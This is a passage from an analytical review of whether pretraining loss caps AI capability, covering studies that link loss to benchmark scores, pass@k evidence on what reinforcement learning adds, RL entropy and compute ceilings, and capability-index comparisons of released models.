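Researchers could get closer with the approach mentioned earlier, in which a model reasons before it predicts each token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) trains a model to do this on ordinary text and rewards it when its guess matches the actual next token. *RLP* (2025) bases the reward on how much reasoning raises the log-probability of the actual token compared with predicting it directly, so the reward also measures how much reasoning helps. If reasoning raises the probability of "4,042" in the earlier multiplication from 5% to 95%, it removes 2.9 nats of loss from that token, but it would remove none from a lottery number.

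The average gain from thinking over a whole test would be a lower bound on the reducible loss. Thinking can also help a model recall a fact, so the gain wouldn't measure reasoning alone. If thinking didn't improve the prediction of a token, that wouldn't prove the token was random, because some answers, such as the prime factors of a large number, may be too hard for the model to find.

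## How well loss predicts performance on tasks

Both sides in the debate about a ceiling assume that a given loss corresponds to a given level of ability. Sceptics doubt that anyone knows this relation well enough to support either side. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This counts against forecasts of a plateau as much as against forecasts of a leap. Pachocki matched losses to abilities mostly after the abilities had appeared. No scaling law gives the loss at which a model could do original research in neuroscience.

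Sceptics can also explain why loss is easier to extrapolate than ability. If a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt gains, as in the quantization model, a researcher can extend the curve without knowing which gains come next.

Researchers can test part of this by checking whether models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities.

### Image models close to their floor

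The most direct early test used pictures. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, shrank about 100 million web images to 32 × 32 pixels and wrote each one as 3,072 numbers, for the red, green and blue levels of every pixel. They then trained networks to predict each number from the ones before it, just as a language model predicts tokens. For a network with N parameters, the loss in nats per number was close to

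L = 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13)

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| 1 million | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| 10 million | 0.21 | 2.41 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 2.36 |

Above about 10 million parameters, the total loss seems to level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million lowers it by only 2%.

To find out whether the models were still improving in other ways, the researchers gave each network a new final layer and trained the whole network to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, into categories. The error rate and the classification loss each fell along a straight power law as the networks grew. Both kept falling well past the size at which the loss on predicting images had begun to flatten. Networks of the same design that learned only from the labelled photographs overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training photographs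 that didn't carry over to new ones. Pretraining made almost no difference to the smallest networks and a large difference to the biggest.

Henighan and colleagues conclude that returns need not diminish as a model's loss approaches the floor, because a lot of important content may lie in the "last few bits". A calculation with ImageNet makes this plausible. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a picture's category carries at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of information. The total loss on a picture is about 7,200 nats. Giving a perfect predictor the category in advance would therefore lower its loss by at most 0.1%.

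The result is evidence against a link between ability and total loss, but it is compatible with a link between ability and reducible loss, which was still falling by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in network size. The fitted formula gives 480 nats of reducible loss per picture at 100 million parameters, so these networks were close to the floor only relative to their total loss. There are other possible explanations. Larger networks may simply make better classifiers, and Henighan and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting.

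They got much closer to the floor with 8 × 8 pixel images. By their formula, a network with a billion parameters comes within about 4 nats per image of a floor of roughly 600, and the reducible loss follows its power law down to that point. But they ran the classification test only on the 32 × 32 networks, so their results don't show how ability changes this close to the floor.

### Models with the same loss

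Henighan and colleagues also trained networks on computer-generated maths problems. Larger networks reached lower training loss, but networks of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well, even on problems harder than any they had trained on.

Language models show a similar pattern. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and school maths. When they plotted scores against training loss, all three models fell on the same curves. A small model that had trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner.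 Another 28 models of various sizes, trained from scratch on different amounts of data, mostly fell on these curves too.

Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence from OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity strongly predicted how well those models did on multiple-choice tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Models of different sizes had similar accuracy at the same perplexity, but not after the same amount of training computation.

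On eight of Du's 12 task sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam test and two versions of the maths test GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Someone who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen MMLU scores stuck at 25% and might have concluded that reducing loss further was useless.

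Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring multiple-choice answers as either right or wrong. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the models gave to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. That probability stayed at chance when loss was above the same threshold.

Models with equal losses did have equal abilities, which partly answers the sceptics. But nobody could have predicted the threshold of 2.2 from the earlier scores, and it can't be used as a warning level for other models because it is specific to one tokenizer and one mixture of text. Du and colleagues also point out that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales. The next small fall in loss could therefore bring a sudden gain in ability, or none.

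### A straight line across many developers' models

Du's models shared their training data. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a relation between loss and task performance among 31 public base models from different developers, with different tokenizers, designs and training sets. They measured loss in bits per character and gave every model the same amount of context. To reduce the risk that models had seen the test text, they collected recent material. They paired web pages with benchmarks of general knowledge, GitHub code with programming benchmarks, and mathematical papers with maths benchmarks.

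Average score on the 12 benchmarks fell in a nearly straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and a model's score typically differed from the line by about three percentage points. Within each of the three subjects, the correlation was around −0.95.

The fit depended on which text was used to measure loss. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with loss on web pages, or general knowledge with loss on code. The Qwen models' maths scores were too high for their loss, probably because the models had trained on benchmark questions, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the maths comparison.

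A straight line is consistent with both the fourth premise of the ceiling argument, that capability rises in proportion to the fall in total loss, and the logarithmic formula, under which capability depends on the reducible loss. Suppose the floor is 0.40 bits per character and five models have losses of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The largest reducible loss is three times the smallest, yet the correlation between the loss L and log(L − 0.40) is 0.987. Given the scatter in real benchmark scores, both formulas would look like straight lines. They differ sharply only for models much closer to the floor.

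The line also can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. The models already averaged more than 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Huang and colleagues think this is why the correlation between loss and score was lower there than on trivia questions. They also excluded poorly trained models, so their straight line leaves out the flat stretches before Du's threshold and near a perfect score.

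### Models at a known floor

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied models at the entropy floor. They generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the entropy and could tell when a model had reached it. One source was a made-up grammar with an entropy of 3.196 nats. The models had to fill in a missing token using the words on both sides of it. This task differs slightly from predicting the next token, but it has the same kind of floor.

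The researchers tested what a network had learned about the grammar by training a simple classifier on its internal activations. The classifier had to identify grammatical categories that never appeared in the text. The table shows its accuracy on two such tasks for networks with 235 million parameters and for an imaginary model that stores the exact probabilities.

| Model | Loss in nats | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
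|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt the classifier | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The accuracies differ even though the losses are almost identical, and the perfect predictor has the lowest accuracy. Larger networks were also more accurate than smaller ones at almost the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar and 2.0 points on more realistic text that an OPT model had written. In one network, accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

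Training can still change a network whose loss is at the floor, because the floor isn't zero. In the earlier "I really like" example, a batch with unusually many sentences ending in "it" shifts even a perfect predictor's parameters one way, and the next batch shifts them back. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a simple training method, these shifts gradually move the network towards parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. In their experiments, networks with such parameters did better on the tasks.

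Any two models at the exact floor give the same probabilities on text from that source, so nobody could tell them apart by having them continue such text. The differences in these results lie in how the networks represent the text, and they matter when someone trains the networks further. Developers do this with base models, so two models with equal losses could still become products of different quality.

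Du and colleagues object that large language models are usually far from the minimum loss, and that Liu's theory doesn't apply there. That was a fair defence of their own curves in 2024. It is less useful to someone who argues that frontier models have almost reached the floor, because Liu's experiments would then be more relevant. In those experiments, ability continued to improve after the loss could fall no further, although the gains were modest and the networks were small.

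### From a probability to an exam mark

Task scores can change erratically even when a model's predictions improve steadily. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces this problem to the way multiple-choice tests convert probabilities into scores.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The test software looks up the probability the model gives to each city as a continuation, rescales the four probabilities so they sum to 1, and marks the model right if Canberra has the largest. The table gives invented probabilities for three models of increasing size.

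| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Surprisal of "Canberra" | Canberra's share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9 nats | 50% | Canberra |
| Medium | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 2.3 nats | 25% | Sydney |
| Large | 40% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.9 nats | 50% | Canberra |

The probability of the correct answer, Canberra, rises from 2% to 10% to 40%, so its surprisal falls steadily. But the small model answers correctly, the medium model gets it wrong, and the large model gets it right again. The medium model has learned that the answer should be a large Australian city, which raises the probability of Canberra but raises that of Sydney more.

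Surprisal depends only on the probability of the correct answer. The mark also depends on how much probability goes to three particular wrong answers, which a scaling law for loss doesn't predict. Using a gentler mark, such as the Brier score, doesn't help. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the four shares and the ideal shares of 100% for Canberra and zero for the rest, so lower is better. These three models score 0.34, 0.84 and 0.40.

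Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 widely used benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That fell to 40% of questions when the score was the correct answer's share of the total probability of the available choices, and further when they marked answers right or wrong.

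Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, because a model that gives a wrong answer high probability on one question needn't do so on another. That helps explain why Huang's average scores track loss so closely while results on individual questions are erratic. But if better general knowledge makes the wrong answers more probable across a whole test, averaging won't remove the effect.

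### Predicting scores in advance

Loss predicts performance on individual tasks much less reliably than it predicts average performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a good relation between loss and average performance. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved smoothly enough for a simple formula in the loss to describe them. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, varied wildly, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or showed no trend.

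Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison between models. Some of the study's models were trained on C4 web pages and others on RedPajama, a mixed collection. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed better at answering questions in a conversation than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed better, although the question-answering scores had not changed. A model trained on more code has a lower loss on code, so its other abilities look poor compared with those of other models at the same loss.

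Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. In one study, scores on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in another study with a wider range. Scores on a common-sense test were erratic in one of these studies and smooth in the other, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

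*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity, whatever their size, design or tokenizer, and credits other researchers with showing this in 2025. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite view the same first author took a year earlier, because models with equal losses can have the same abilities even if no one can predict how those abilities will change when loss next falls. Du's models showed this pattern around a loss of 2.2. The condition that training data be the same also fits the reversal between C4 and RedPajama. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves don't meet that condition, and later training can raise scores without changing loss.

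One way to forecast a model's score on a task is to predict its loss from the planned amount of computation, then predict the score from that loss. The first step can fail. The 2026 paper tried to fit scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Models this small are very sensitive to their training settings, such as how much each step changes the parameters. The researchers couldn't recover a reliable law when they tried 16 or fewer combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still warn against relying on the exact losses it predicts for much larger models, because small errors in the law grow the further it is extrapolated.

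Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from training computation, without predicting the loss first. In 130 experiments at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula relating computation to accuracy. They then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any in the fit. These predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points when the loss was predicted first. Loss and accuracy were closely related in these models, but errors in predicting the loss carried over into the predicted scores.

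### Why benchmarks and loss flatten at different times

The Apple formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The formula resembles a scaling law for loss without the floor E, and it gives an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays close to zero, climbs quickly and then slows down as it approaches 100%.

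This formula can be combined with a scaling law for loss. If the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−s), then C is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/s), and substituting this into the Apple formula gives

−ln Q = k × (L − E)^(α/s)

for some constant k. On the Chinchilla estimates, a hundredfold increase in computation halves the reducible loss, so s is about 0.15. If α is 0.30, the exponent α/s is 2, and each halving of the reducible loss divides −ln Q by four. The table applies this to two invented benchmarks, starting from Chinchilla's estimated loss.

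| Computation relative to Chinchilla | Total loss | Score on an easy benchmark | Score on a hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 88% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 97% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy benchmark flattens before the loss does. After the first hundredfold increase, it has only three points left to gain, while nearly half of the original reducible loss remains. The hard benchmark makes its biggest gain, 47 points, during the second increase, when the total loss falls by only 0.06. Either benchmark alone would give a misleading idea of how near the models were to the floor.

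Du's flat stretch, Huang's straight line and the crowded scores near the top of HellaSwag could therefore be different parts of the same kind of S-shaped curve. But Du's thresholds may be sharper than this formula allows, since scores on those tests didn't rise at all until the loss fell to 2.2.

Krajewski and colleagues assume that unlimited computation would bring accuracy to 100%, so their formula isn't evidence against a lower ceiling on ability. They had no models near the limit to test the assumption. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 2,500 times less than the 10^26 that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most of the Claude models of 2026. The results also apply to a fixed training mixture. When they trained models on C4 alone, the formula still worked for general questions, but scores on code and maths stayed near chance.

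Benchmark scores can level off below 100% because of flaws in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a lower maximum to allow for this. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, and its score will stop rising there even if its loss is still far from the floor.

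## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

If RL only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, whatever limits pretraining also limits the finished model. But models could keep improving after their loss has stopped falling if RL can produce solutions the base model would practically never have found. A base model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally, so researchers let it try each problem many times before they credit RL with a new ability.

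### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average success rate over all the benchmark's problems. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and RL raises that chance to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40.

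| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The RL-trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts because the base model still has some chance of solving every problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover repeatedly. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on maths, programming and problems with pictures, before and after RL. The RL versions did better when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

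Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a school maths test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programs also rarely pass a full set of tests by luck, and the programming results showed the same crossover.

They also found the problems the RL model could solve on AIME 2024 were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. On two of these problems, the base model assigned the RL model's solutions about the same probability as its own most likely answers. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

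Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did better than RL. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had acquired much of its own reasoning through RL, so this result doesn't show that distillation can replace RL.

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer among k attempts. Without a checker, a user gains little from a model that is right once in 100 attempts, so RL's improvement on the first attempt has great practical value even if it adds no new solutions. The measure also becomes meaningless when k is astronomically large, because randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to what a base model can reach in hundreds or a few thousand attempts.

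### Longer training

One objection was that these RL runs were too short and covered subjects the base models already knew well. In the ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and argued that RL could greatly extend a model's reasoning in less familiar areas. They kept a KL penalty to preserve variety, but periodically reset the reference model to the current one so that the penalty didn't permanently tie training to the original model.

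*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL and several other RL-trained models with their starting models, question by question. Both models in each pair had at least 1,024 attempts at every question, and in some cases many more.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
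| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

After RL, every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses, because if RL had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance can still affect individual questions, since a model that succeeds on average once in 5,000 attempts may or may not succeed during the test.

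The ratio exaggerates the imbalance. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 questions and missed 841, so it had three times as many to lose as to gain. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the missed ones. The missed questions were probably harder, so that gain isn't obviously poor. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison measures what more RL adds to a model that had already benefited from RL indirectly.

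The results varied widely by task. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a planning task called BoxNet, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues show.

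ProRL's progress stopped after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (2025) restarted it by raising the number of attempts per problem in each step from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 3% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 64% chance. After 98 more hours of training with the larger groups, three average scores were 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the old method reached in 134 hours. The gains are small, but they show that the plateau came at least partly from how ProRL searched for solutions.

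### When the set of solvable problems grows

Work in 2026 suggests that both sides found real effects, but on different kinds of problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 maths problems. On maths tests, accuracy on the first attempt usually rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised Qwen's first-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

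Pass@1024 can rise without the model learning a new method. If a model uses a suitable approach once in 5,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 19%. Making that approach ten times as common raises pass@1024 to 87%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the base and RL models used, sampling 16 solutions per question from each. RL reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. For example, on a programming question where the base model always compared pairs directly, the RL model usually used binary search. Sixteen samples can't establish that the base model lacked a method, since a method with a 5% chance of appearing in each solution has a 44% chance of appearing in none of them.

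They explain the mixed results with a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In this model, RL on maths makes some strategies more common, and this carries over to other tasks, helping on those that need the favoured strategies and hurting on those that need strategies RL has suppressed. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction in which pass@1024 moved on a programming test, which fits this account.

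In another experiment, most of RL's benefit came from a small number of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL version's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

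The base model could therefore produce most of a solution once something else had made a few decisions for it, but it couldn't reliably make those decisions itself. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice at the same positions, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The substitution also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone, though they used more computation because both ran at every step.

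### New combinations of old skills

Researchers rarely know everything in a model's pretraining data, so they can't be sure that a method was new to the model. They can be surer with invented tasks. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model separate functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the model to combine them, and this ability carried over to new settings.

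Qu's experiments with three small models show when this fails. Some models could carry out every separate step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, so RL had no success to reinforce and they didn't improve. After modest training on worked examples that combined the steps, RL produced large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a similar remedy, in which a teacher gave a little help on problems slightly too hard for the model. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did.

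Some combinations of skills seem much easier to learn than others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After RL, it solved 60–70% of tasks that combined skills in ways it hadn't practised, up from almost none. It still solved almost none that involved a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL greatly improved individual skills, but the gains often didn't carry over to problems that needed two of them together. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in programs because a model can join existing modules, while a combined maths problem may need a new idea.

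*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in experiments with controlled pretraining data. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This explains much of the dispute. On standard maths tests, which pretraining covers heavily, the base model can already solve most problems given enough attempts, so RL can add little.

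These studies mostly use small models and short training runs. They show that RL can produce abilities the base model practically lacked, but not how far a frontier laboratory can extend the process by repeatedly training on slightly harder problems.

### A ceiling from lost variety

RL also has plateaus of its own. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and policy entropy H, the randomness of the model's own choices during training, followed

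R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants. The quantity e^H is the perplexity of the model's own output, or roughly how many tokens it is choosing among at each step. Performance rises in a straight line as this number falls towards one. With invented values of 0.15 for a and 0.65 for b, the law gives these results.

| Policy entropy H in nats | e^H | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
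| 0.5 | 1.65 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

At zero entropy the model's outputs no longer vary, so it has nothing more to learn from them, and its performance has reached its ceiling of b − a, which is 50% here.

Entropy usually falls during RL because training mostly rewards choices that were already likely. Suppose a model picks one approach 90% of the time and another 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. Rewarding the common approach until it reaches 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20 nats, while rewarding the rare one until it reaches 20% raises it to 0.50. The first effect dominates because a model tries its likely choices far more often and they are usually the better ones. Cui and colleagues derive a more general result, that entropy falls when the covariance between a token's probability and the size of its update is positive, and they found that it stayed mostly positive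 throughout training.

They then restricted updates on the tokens that contributed most to the decline in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to their method in an RL software library, gives results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under the best version of their method. That version averaged 52.2% on seven maths benchmarks, against 45.8% for GRPO. The ceiling therefore comes from the training method, and a different method can raise it.

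Entropy doesn't reliably predict performance across methods either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that their rankings on reasoning tests didn't match their rankings by entropy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 71.0% on a maths test, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Cui and colleagues' law describes runs that do nothing to control entropy, so it shouldn't be read as a general limit on RL.

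### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured a different ceiling. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning maths. Its success rate on held-out problems followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is the amount of computation used for RL, and A is the success rate the curve approaches as C increases without limit. M is the value of C at which the success rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

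Suppose a model starts at 30% and approaches 60%, with M at 2,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. It reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000. Another fourfold increase in GPU-hours would add just over one percentage point.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and performance over the next 50,000 closely followed the extrapolated curve. So RL appears to have a ceiling for a given model, method and set of problems.

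Some choices changed the ceiling A substantially. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision reduced a mismatch between the software that generates the model's attempts and the software that trains it, which round numbers differently and so calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. A different RL objective and a larger batch of attempts could also raise A. Other choices, such as the order of the problems or a penalty for long answers, mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

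Here, a rounding error unrelated to the entropy of human text lowered the apparent limit on performance by nine points, so a plateau in RL is weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of what its base model can support. The formula also describes a fixed set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues didn't measure whether the same model would have learned more from harder ones.

A larger mixture-of-experts base model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computation and had a higher ceiling, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments.

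### What RL gains cost

Even if RL can keep raising the ceiling on capability, developers may not be able to afford the computation. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how much it would take, using charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. A hundredfold increase in RL computation raised o1's score on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL computation. Letting a trained model think for longer achieved the same improvement with 100 times as much computation when running the model.

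Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, matching that step takes a million times as much RL compute.

Early RL gains took little extra compute because developers had been using so little. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the training total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL compute makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought the leading laboratories were close to that point and that the period of RL gains for little extra compute was nearly over.

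The estimate relies on one kind of test and a few charts, some without numbers on the computation axis. It also assumes that the rate at which computation improves performance stays about the same, but Khatri and colleagues improved both that rate and the performance ceiling by changing the method. Progress continued after Ord wrote, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, so that progress doesn't show that RL came to need less computation.

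### Released models with the same loss

Commercial models have had far more RL than the models in most of these experiments. The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. The losses come from data Pachocki published. The scores are Anthropic's, so the comparison probably originated with Kaplan, who set the two companies' losses beside their ECI trends.

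Epoch AI's public scores give nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* puts GPT-4o at 128, and its list of frontier models puts o3 at 147, a gap of 19 points. On a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, a gain of 22 points would raise a model's score from 10% to about 91%.

RL may not be the only difference, since OpenAI had 11 months between the two releases to change other parts of the training. The ECI also doesn't hold thinking time constant, because Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across different thinking-time settings. Part of o3's lead therefore comes from using more computation per answer. RL taught o3 to make good use of that computation, so the effects of RL and extra computation are hard to separate.

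The wider trend is also consistent with a large contribution from RL. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The timing matches only roughly, since Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, five months before those models came out.

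Ivanov tried to separate improvement in pretraining from everything else. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well their base models predicted web pages, code and other text. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and he corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

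ECI = constant + m × (loss of the base model) + n × (release date)

The coefficient n estimates how much higher a model would score than one with the same base-model loss released a year earlier. It was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9), so improvement at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as the overall trend (95% interval 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the result changed little when Ivanov measured loss only on code or only on web pages.

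The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, so the 6.9 points don't isolate RL's contribution. They also include the effects of longer thinking, better software around the training and, quite possibly, distillation from stronger closed models. Some of the gain may come from pretraining. Base models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama models showed, and developers may have learned to choose data that produces more capable models at a given loss. Errors in the measured loss could also inflate the 6.9 points, because loss tends to fall over time and the date term in the formula would absorb some of its effect.

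The sample is also small, at 19 models. Some laboratories contributed several, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. All 19 models already reasoned before answering, so the regression does not cover the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models that separates o3 from GPT-4o.

Even with these limits, the improvement of open models at a fixed loss strengthens the case, based on GPT-4o and o3, that pretraining loss alone does not set a ceiling on capability. This holds whether or not the extra ability was latent in the base model, because the finished model can reliably do things that its predecessor with the same loss could not do reliably.

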